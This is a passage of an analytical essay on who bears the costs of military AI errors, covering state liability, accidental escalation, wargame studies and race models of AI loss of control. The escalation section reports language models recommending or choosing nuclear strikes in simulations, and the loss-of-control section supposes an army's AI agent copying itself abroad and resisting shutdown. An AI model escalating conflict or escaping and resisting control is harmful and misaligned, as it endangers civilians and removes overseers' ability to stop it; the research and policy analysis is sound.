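American soldiers face a similar barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their military service. Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, and his widow blamed a defective heating system. The same rule would block a claim by the family of a pilot shot down by an American missile battery. Makers of military equipment can also defend themselves against soldiers' claims if the government approved precise specifications,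 the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about.

American courts do not award damages for mistaken deaths in combat, whether the victim was an Iranian passenger or an American pilot. But a soldier's family receives money without having to prove fault. In 2005, the Pentagon proposed doubling what survivors of those killed in combat zones could immediately receive, including life insurance, to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Death Benefits*. The proposed total was 200 times the usual payment for an Iraqi civilian's death. The government does not bear all of the cost, because soldiers contribute to their insurance premiums.

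Much of the remaining pressure comes from voters and members of Congress. Congress created an exception to the Feres rule in 2019 after Richard Stayskal, a Green Beret whose military doctors had missed his lung cancer, lobbied for it. Service members can now claim compensation for medical malpractice through the Pentagon, but they still cannot sue. Senators also forced a friendly-fire inquiry in the 1990s after Corporal Fielder's death.

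Foreign victims occasionally find advocates in Washington, but an Iraqi family without one had no comparable influence. Marla Ruzicka, a young American aid worker, persuaded Congress to fund help for civilians harmed by American operations before a bomb killed her in Baghdad in 2005. By 2007 the Iraqi fund named after her had supported 768 projects worth more than $17.8 million, GAO reported. The projects included medical care and vocational training, but none of the money went directly to victims.

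### Crootof's proposal for war torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious wrongs caused by their autonomous weapons, without proof of fault. War crimes generally require somebody to have acted wilfully, which can include recklessness. If an autonomous weapon slaughtered civilians and nobody had intended it or recklessly ignored the risk, there would generally be no war crime to prosecute. Crootof compared this with industrial accidents, for which courts developed strict liability.

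Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to every kind of weapon. States would pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. Criminal trials would continue alongside the payments, much as a drunk driver can face both a prosecution and a civil claim.

In Shavell's terms, this would replace a negligence rule with strict liability, which would give an army a reason to fly fewer missions of doubtful value. The effect would depend on the amount paid per death. At the Iran Air rates, the 157 deaths that Airwars counted in Minab would cost between $24 million and $47 million, about as much as one of the F-15Es lost over Kuwait. That is small relative to the Pentagon's overall budget, but it would matter to a command that had to pay from its own.

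Space law provides a precedent: under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. In 1978, Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the clean-up and claimed C$6 million. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, paid C$3 million in 1981, about a fifth of the clean-up cost. Agreeing to the convention was easier because both superpowers launched satellites and either could have been the victim. A state that expects to use armed drones abroad and never to be harmed by them has less reason to sign a similar treaty for drones.

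### Objections to making states pay

Enforcement is the most serious problem. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Iran's claim over the airliner relied partly on the 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States ended after Iran sued it again in 2018, so that route is not available to Minab's families. Even a favourable judgment may not lead to payment. In 1986, the court found that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 after a government friendlier to the United States came to power.

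Liability could also encourage armies to hide the harm they cause. The Pentagon decides for itself which reports of civilian deaths are credible. If it had to pay $249,000 for each death it acknowledged, accepting the 71 further deaths that Airwars counted in Yemen in 2025 would cost it almost $18 million. Officials would have a new reason to doubt witnesses or classify the dead as combatants, and without reliable records, the next mistake could be harder to prevent. Independent investigators would reduce this problem, but a state at war is unlikely to give them its strike footage.

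A related worry is that commanders might feel less reluctant to risk civilian lives if they knew that the families would be paid. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, found a similar effect in Israeli day-care centres. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. This worry is a good argument against small payments that replace other sanctions. It is weaker against Crootof's version, which keeps war crimes trials, and high enough payments would discourage the conduct even if nobody felt guilty.

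Limiting liability to autonomous weapons would give armies a reason to use other weapons, even ones that kill more bystanders. Suppose an autonomous drone kills one bystander in every 50 strikes and an older artillery system kills one in every 10. If only the drone's victims receive compensation, the army can avoid paying by using artillery. Crootof's broader proposal removes this incentive by covering every weapon.

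Full liability would also make the attacker pay when the enemy had deliberately placed its troops among civilians, which might give the enemy another reason to do so. Courts could reduce the payment in such cases, but they would have to establish the facts during a war. False claims would add to the cost. GAO found that some Iraqis had probably obtained duplicate payments by misrepresenting what had happened.

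### Ukraine's claims commission

The most ambitious current compensation scheme covers damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An international register in The Hague began accepting claims in 2024. In December 2025, more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which would decide what each claimant is owed.

People claiming reparation from Russia should not need to show that a particular strike was careless or unlawful. Russia's invasion of Ukraine itself breached international law, so Russia owes reparation for the harm it caused, including harm from target recognition errors in Lancet drones. On paper, Russia's share of the cost is therefore close to 1.

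But Russia is not taking part, and the most obvious source of money is the roughly €210 billion of its central bank's assets that the European Union has frozen. The World Bank and its partners estimated in February 2025 that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years. If Russia expects to lose the frozen assets and pay nothing more, destroying another apartment block adds nothing to what it pays in compensation. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Russia might be more careful if it expected to pay the whole bill eventually, for example to get sanctions lifted.

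The nearest precedent is the UN commission that handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It finished in 2022 after paying out $52.4 billion, mostly from a levy on Iraqi oil sales. Iraq did pay, but it had lost the war and the Security Council controlled its exports. For many deaths, the commission paid a fixed $2,500 per claimant, the same figure American commanders later used in Iraq, though families could claim further losses separately.

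Iraq also had to pay for damage from military operations by either side. When a coalition bomb hit the wrong building in Kuwait, Iraq was therefore liable and the coalition paid nothing. If Ukraine's commission follows this rule, Russia will owe compensation when a Ukrainian interceptor falls on a Ukrainian home. That seems fair to the victims, and Ukraine would still want to protect its own citizens, but the payments would do nothing to make its air defences safer.

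### The mandate agreed in Geneva

Rules specific to autonomous weapons could make liability easier to establish, because a victim's state could point to a broken rule instead of arguing about what a reasonable commander would have done. For example, a treaty might require armies to keep logs, limit how long a weapon can search for targets, or forbid machine-selected attacks in towns. If an army broke one of these rules and a mistaken strike followed, the strike would be a breach even if the officer in charge had acted in good faith.

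On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to work on an agreement about autonomous weapons. Press accounts of the decision differ sharply but are compatible. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as a step forward, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gave the target date. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, described a failed attempt to start negotiating a binding treaty. Most states went to Geneva wanting binding rules, but Russia objected, and the United States was also reluctant. Under the mandate that survived, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

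A non-binding text would not change the law of state responsibility, because a state does not owe reparation for ignoring a recommendation. It could still influence what courts and governments consider reasonable, and armies might adopt parts of it in their own manuals. A binding text would need the agreement of all 128 parties to the convention, including the states that already field these weapons and would face most of the claims.

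## Who pays for an accidental escalation?

A state that starts a fight by mistake bears some of the losses even if no court holds it liable, because its adversary can shoot back. The adversary loses people too, and countries outside the conflict may lose trade or food. How the losses are divided depends on how far the fighting escalates.

### From a border skirmish to a nuclear exchange

No government has acknowledged that an AI error started a war, so the best guides to who would pay are conflicts that started in other ways and estimates for hypothetical wars.

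In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand at Galwan, on their disputed Himalayan border. India lost 20 soldiers, and China later acknowledged four deaths. If a patrol robot had started the fight by mistake, bystanders would have lost almost nothing, and the state that fielded the robot would have suffered 83% of the deaths if it was India or 17% if it was China.

A regional war costs bystanders far more. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or around 10% of global output. It put the loss at 40% of Taiwan's economy, 17% of China's and 7% of America's. Given the size of those economies, other countries would bear about half of the total. The estimate leaves out deaths, which would fall mostly on the combatants. The war with Iran is a smaller example of a war that imposes costs on neutral countries. Traffic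 through the Strait of Hormuz has fallen significantly since it began, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a nuclear war, most of the victims could be in neutral countries. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled several nuclear wars. In the smallest war, India and Pakistan use 100 warheads of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb and kill 27 million people directly. Soot from burning cities then dims the sun and harvests fail, which leaves 255 million people around the world without food by the end of the second year. The model assumes that countries stop trading food. The result also depends on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated in 2018 that far less would than the model assumes.

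| Conflict | Harm | Borne by the combatants | Borne by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galwan clash, 2020 | 24 soldiers dead, by official counts | Almost all | Almost none |
| Hypothetical war over Taiwan | About $10 trillion of lost output | About half | About half |
| Hypothetical exchange of 100 warheads between India and Pakistan | 27 million killed, 255 million without food | About 30% | About 70% |

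The last row assumes that hunger would strike every country in proportion to its population and kill everyone left without food. On the same assumptions, and with the direct deaths split evenly, Pakistan would suffer only about 8% of the total harm, but that would be 21 million deaths, about one Pakistani in twelve.

The state that fielded the system tends to bear a smaller share of the total loss as a war grows, but its own loss becomes much larger. A self-interested state bases its safety spending on its own loss, so it should take more care to prevent nuclear accidents than accidents with border robots, if it believes the danger is real.

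Border robots can still be worth a lot of care, because a skirmish can grow into a war. Suppose a skirmish kills 20 of a state's soldiers and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a war that kills 100,000 of its people. The risk of war adds 100 expected deaths, five times as many as the skirmish. An officer who sets the robot's rules by the size of past skirmishes would leave out most of the expected deaths in their own country.

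### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

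Petrov's doubts were statistically sound. If the chance of an American attack on any given night were 1 in 100,000, and Oko caught every attack but raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had the same problem, with few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft.

The Soviet Union could have lost almost everything by launching on a false alarm, yet by Petrov's account it had rushed Oko into service before the system was reliable. It feared a surprise attack, and the United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

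Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) how machine learning could make such errors more likely. He points out that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. An enemy might also find a way to fool it.

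The people on watch might also trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when other instruments were correct.

Horowitz also describes possible benefits. Tired and angry people make mistakes that software might not, and faster detection could give a leader more minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

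### Machines that react to each other

Two systems can start a fight even if each works as its designers intended. Suppose two border guns each answer incoming fire with twice as many shots. One stray shot draws two in reply, then four, and if each reply takes two seconds, the tenth is 1,024 shots and comes within 20 seconds. Neither army would find the problem by testing its own gun alone, and each keeps its firing rules secret from the other.

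Stock markets have had a similar accident, but an exchange could pause trading, while two hostile armies have no authority above them that can stop both. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices had already fallen more than 4% when automated trading helped push them down another 5% to 6% within minutes. A futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later required pauses when a share price moves too fast.

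Horowitz and Paul Scharre described the broader danger in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. They wrote that a human soldier can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that no AI system of the time could. That gap has narrowed because language models now handle vague instructions well, but many drones run much simpler software, and commanders still cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.

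Horowitz and Scharre noted that drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the strait. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In that case, the absence of a crew helped to prevent a war, but it could also encourage states to send drones where they would not risk a pilot.

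The intent behind a drone flight is also hard to judge. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not been aiming at Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Polish leaders did not believe the incursion was a mistake. Horowitz argues that software makes an honest excuse harder to prove, because outsiders cannot see how much of a system's behaviour is autonomous.

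### Advice from language models

Language models could contribute to an escalation by advising decision-makers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each play the leader of a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. Occasionally the game replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

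At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

These results are weak evidence of how a real government's adviser would behave. The states were invented, in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and no humans played for comparison. The game also didn't specify what a leader should value, which left that choice to the models. A player that aims mainly to win has little reason to take a famine in a neutral country into account.

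*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with more data. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the AI company Scale AI gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the wording and the country being advised, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

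Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. A 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would produce at least one use in nearly half of games. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a low rate per question could be less reassuring than it sounds. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and Payne's more extreme scenarios.

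Jensen and colleagues also found the advice unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of the prompts it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although this could partly reflect real differences in strategy. The test was multiple choice, so models could not recommend steps such as asking for more information, and it had no human answers for comparison.

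Framing also affects escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines the language of the prompt and, according to Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

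Wording can make a model calmer as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They scored each country's actions for escalation and ran each version ten times. Making the model's answers less random cut the average score by 48%. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. The study covered only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals.

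Even a state that would bear only a small part of the damage from an escalation should want such an easy fix, unless it thinks that caution will make it lose. Payne's results could encourage that fear. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. A government that saw those scores might prefer the more aggressive adviser, much as an army lowers its firing threshold when it fears missing an enemy.

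### Does a secure arsenal make a state careful?

Horowitz argues that nuclear states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI if they are confident in their second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such states can wait before responding, so they have less need for a machine that decides quickly.

The firing-threshold formula gives the same result. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would do a state 100 units of harm. If its submarines would survive a real attack, waiting too long might do it only 10 units of harm, so it should launch only when it is more than 91% sure that an attack is real. If a real attack would destroy its arsenal and waiting would also do it 100 units of harm, the threshold falls to 50%. The state bears the same share of the harm in both cases.

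Horowitz thinks this may explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core of their nuclear systems while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. Autocrats might also want machines because they do not trust their soldiers to obey.

He acknowledges that the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Cold War history gives his argument mixed support. The United States stopped keeping nuclear bombers in the air as it came to rely on missiles and submarines, which fits his argument. But both superpowers kept the ability to launch land-based missiles on warning of an attack, even though they had submarines that could retaliate later.

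Speed and rivalry have the opposite effect. As in the race models described earlier, rivals may cut testing short even though a disaster would hurt both. Horowitz and Scharre noted that this pressure has usually been greatest just before and during a war, when a mistake could do the most damage.

A secure arsenal also does not slow a battle between drones. Horowitz accepts that leaders who fear a very fast conventional defeat might let local commanders use nuclear weapons or plan to launch on warning. AI could also weaken a state's ability to strike back by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. He doubts this will happen soon, since launchers move before a strike arrives and underwater drones have limited power and communications. If he is wrong, a state that got better at finding its rival's submarines would make that rival quicker to fire.

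### Which promises bind anyone?

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that a government could drop without breaking a treaty. They also don't rule out AI shaping the warnings and options that the human sees.

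The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, originally between the United States and the Soviet Union, is binding. It requires warships to avoid collisions and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz credits the agreement with reducing the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

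Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would share information about what they deploy and tell each other about accidents. It would be harder to police, because a captain can see a gun pointing at the ship but not the software in a drone. Each state would also worry that sharing information would help its rival build better systems. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

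About 60 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but Russia and China have not, and it is not legally binding. It calls for testing, senior review of risky uses and the ability to switch off systems that misbehave. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this before other states endorsed the declaration.

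In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a separate AI dialogue would meet by November. ABC News reported that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

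Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

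Stronger limits would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Nobody has an equally accepted test for whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Even nuclear arms control is shrinking, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

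### Has sharing the cost produced more care?

Governments seem to treat escalation more seriously than harm that falls only on foreigners. In the month it agreed to the incident channel with Beijing, Washington sent no delegation to the NATO meeting on protecting civilians. Rivals that agree on little else have made similar promises about nuclear weapons.

India's response to an accident in March 2022 also suggests that states punish mistakes more harshly when the victim can retaliate. During maintenance, India's air force accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, a nuclear power that could have fired back. The missile killed nobody and did little damage. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later and dismissed three officers within six months. This was much harsher than the discipline that followed the destruction of Iran Air 655, which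 killed 290 people.

However, most of these measures require little money or sacrifice. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons mostly rules out something generals do not want anyway, since they like to control their own forces. A communication channel probably costs much less than the $80 million a year that the United States once spent on its civilian-protection programme. No government has published what it spends on preventing AI-driven escalation, so we do not know whether the total exceeds that amount.

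States also concentrate this care on nuclear launch decisions, where their own losses would be greatest. The hypothesis predicts this, but unlike border drones, nuclear war has also frightened the public for 80 years and has its own diplomats and treaties. The Soviet Union's haste with Oko also suggests that a state may not test a system properly before relying on it, even when its own destruction is at stake.

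Neutral countries have the least influence over an accidental escalation. Most of the people who might starve after a war between India and Pakistan live in other countries, whose governments are not party to a hotline between the two.

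## Is the world only as safe from loss of control as its least careful state?

A loss of control over AI, like a nuclear famine, could kill people in countries that did nothing to cause it. A government could test its own systems thoroughly and still suffer because another government did not. If one careless state is enough to cause a disaster, extra care by the others may achieve little, and everyone's safety depends largely on whether that state has a reason to be more careful.

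### How separate efforts add up

Economists would call protection from a loss-of-control disaster a *public good*, because no country can keep others from benefiting and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn that states may free-ride on safety work that others pay for.

The damage from free-riding depends on how the separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983).

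| Type of public good | Everyone's protection depends on | Example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Securing the computers that an escaped system could take over |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Several batteries firing at one incoming missile | Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI |
| Weakest link | The smallest single effort | A dike around an island, with each landowner building one stretch | Keeping every state's own systems under control |

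On Hirshleifer's island, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch of dike, so a landowner who builds higher than the neighbours wastes money.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these distinctions to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus circulated anywhere. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and countries could then stop vaccinating. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, because one capable country could do it for everyone.

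### One careless state among ten

Loss of control is naturally described as a *weakest link* problem, because an AI system is software and can cross borders. Suppose an army gives a capable AI agent wide access to its networks to defend them, and the agent starts to pursue something its commanders never intended. If it copies itself to computers abroad before they notice, neither the army nor anyone else can simply switch it off. Other states' tests of their own agents would not have prevented this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, makes the general point that malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere.

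A state also needs a very capable system to cause a global disaster. A careless army with a simple drone can kill a family in a van, but the drone will not escape onto the internet and resist being shut down. For now, only a few states could be the weakest link. That number will grow if developers publish very capable models or spies steal them.

But careful states still matter, because each may also carry some risk. Suppose nine states each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one careless state has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 27%, so the world is less safe than its least careful state. If the nine careful states halved their risks, the total would fall to 24%, and if the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to 18%. Improving the worst state does more good, but improving the others also helps, which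 it would not do on Hirshleifer's island.

Defences weaken the weakest-link argument further. If other states could stop nine out of ten escaped systems before they did much harm, the 27% would fall to about 3%. Much of that defence would work as a sum, since each secured computer is one fewer place for an escaped system to run. Some of it could be a best shot, such as one company's detection software that everyone uses. The nine-in-ten figure may be optimistic, though, because the most dangerous escapes would involve the most capable systems, and a defensive AI might share the flaw that caused the escape.

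Safety research could also be a best shot, with one laboratory's discovery protecting everyone, but only if the careless state uses that discovery. A great power might pay for the research alone if its own benefit exceeded the cost. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call states in that position a "privileged group". But a method that makes weapons slower or weaker might spread quickly among armies that already worry about control and never reach the careless one.

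Rivals may also hesitate to share safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several reasons. Safety work can make AI more capable as a side effect, and it may help a rival catch up. Cooperation could also expose other sensitive technology or give someone an opening to do harm. According to the paper, shared safety protocols and methods for verifying agreements are more promising subjects for cooperation.

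### Matching the others can pay

In theory, states should provide a weakest-link good more readily than one that depends on the sum of their efforts. Suppose ten identical states can each take a safety measure that costs 1. If their efforts add up, and each measure gives every state a benefit of 0.3, all ten measures together would give each state 3. But no state will act out of self-interest, because its own measure would cost it 1 and bring it only 0.3.

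Now suppose each state still gains 3 from the full set of measures, but only if all ten states act. If the other nine have acted, the tenth gives up 1 and gains 3, so it acts too, which was Hirshleifer's encouraging result.

The tenth state's measure is worth 30 to the world but only 3 to the state itself. Its cost share is 10%, the same as in the first case, yet it does exactly what is best for everyone. Self-interest can be enough even when most of the benefit goes to others, as it can when a state bears a small share of an enormous loss.

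However, doing nothing is also stable. If one state refuses, the other nine gain nothing from their own measures, so they have no reason to take them. A state could refuse out of malice, but it would also refuse if it thought the danger was exaggerated and expected a benefit of 0.5 instead of 3, because the measures cost 1.

Other states could pay to make the least careful state's AI weapons safer. After the Cold War, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991. The programme helped to take thousands of nuclear warheads out of service. The United States paid because a stolen warhead could have ended up in an American city. Rivalry between the two countries had eased by then, and Russia later withdrew from most of the cooperation. Paying a current enemy to make its AI weapons more reliable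 would be much harder to defend in Congress.

### What happened when people played the game

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested whether people match each other. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

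Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round, the students learned the group's lowest number.

Many students chose high numbers in the first round, but no group's lowest number was above 4. Those students then chose lower numbers to limit their losses, and within a few rounds the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, where it stayed.

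Pairs did much better, and most reached 7 when the same two people played together repeatedly. Players whose partners changed every round did worse, which suggests that players needed to learn what to expect from a particular person.

Group size makes such a difference because a careful player has to trust everyone at once. Suppose each of the other players has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and otherwise chooses 1. Choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. That chance is 90% in a pair but only 23% in a group of 15, so even a player who trusts each of the others this much should choose 1.

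Later experiments found ways out of the trap:

- Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs and added people slowly, letting newcomers see how the group had played. Some groups of 12 then kept up high effort, which groups that started at that size did not.
- Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) raised the reward for coordination after groups of four had got stuck. Effort improved, a small increase worked as well as a large one, and most of the gain survived when they cut the reward again.
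- Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to interact with. Even large groups reached the best outcome, because players excluded anyone who chose a low number.

States could copy the first two methods, perhaps by starting with an agreement between two or three of them and letting others join. Exclusion is less useful against loss of control, because an alliance that refuses to share intelligence or chips with a careless government could still be harmed by that government's mistakes.

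Students played these games for about a dollar a round, while governments can talk, sign agreements and sometimes inspect each other. Governments can also hide what they are doing, whereas the students were always told the lowest number chosen. The games played in pairs are the most encouraging comparison, because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and have dealt with each other for decades. But both students in a pair lost money if either chose a low number, whereas an army that cuts corners might win a war.

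### Polborn's race between rivals

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds this possibility to the weakest-link problem. Each player i in his model chooses x, which measures how loosely it controls its technology. Looser control makes the technology stronger. It also brings everyone closer to a danger point whose position nobody knows, and F(x) is the probability that level x is past that point. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest player, at x_max. Player i's expected payoff is

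[1 − F(x_max)] · π_i · x_i^α/(x_1^α + … + x_N^α) − F(x_max)

Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe. Otherwise, one player wins a prize, which player i values at π_i. The fraction is player i's chance of winning, and α measures how decisive a lead is. If one of two players is 10% ahead, its chance of winning is 62% when α is 5 and 87% when α is 20.

A player with tighter control than its rival is less likely to win, and it gets no extra safety because the rival's looser control sets the level of risk. It therefore loosens its control to match the rival's. In any equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice, all players have equally loose control, even if some care much less about winning.

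The player that values victory most determines how loose that common level is, because it is the most tempted to loosen it further and the others will follow.

Suppose two states each value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Levels up to x = 0.2 carry no risk, and from there to x = 1 the risk is F(x) = x − 0.2. If both states stay at 0.2, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 0.1, so its expected payoff is 0.05.

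A state that moves to 0.21 creates a 1% risk of catastrophe, an expected loss to itself of about 0.01. When α is 5, moving would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which is worth about 0.006, so it stays where it is. When α is 20, moving would raise its chance to 73%, which is worth about 0.023, so it moves and the other state follows.

They stop only when going further is no longer worth the risk. Polborn's condition for this is

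(N − 1)/N² · απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ x·F′(x)/(1 − F(x))

where π is the value of victory to the keenest player. The left side measures the gain from pulling slightly ahead. The right side is the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when control becomes 1% looser. In this example the condition becomes 0.0238α ≤ x/(1.2 − x). The right side equals 0.2 at the safe level, so two states can stay there as long as α is no more than 8.4. When α is 20, the safest equilibrium is at about x = 0.39, where the risk of catastrophe is 18.7%.

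Each state then has an expected payoff of −0.146. Either would have been better off losing the race for certain to a careful rival, since losing without a catastrophe has a payoff of 0.

| Players | Value of victory | Decisiveness (α) | Risk in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 for both | 5 | None |
| 2 | 0.1 for one, 0.5 for the other | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 for both | 20 | 19% |
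| 3 | 0.1 for all | 20 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1 for all | 20 | 11% |

Polborn's condition rules out only small loosenings. With three or more players, a player can gain from a large loosening even when a small one would not help, so the last two rows also allow for large ones.

In the second row, one ambitious state can raise the risk from zero to 20%, even though its rival's views have not changed. Every row also has a much worse equilibrium, in which both states drop all limits, the risk is 80%, and neither can reduce it alone. Polborn notes Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, though the student groups of 15 did not.

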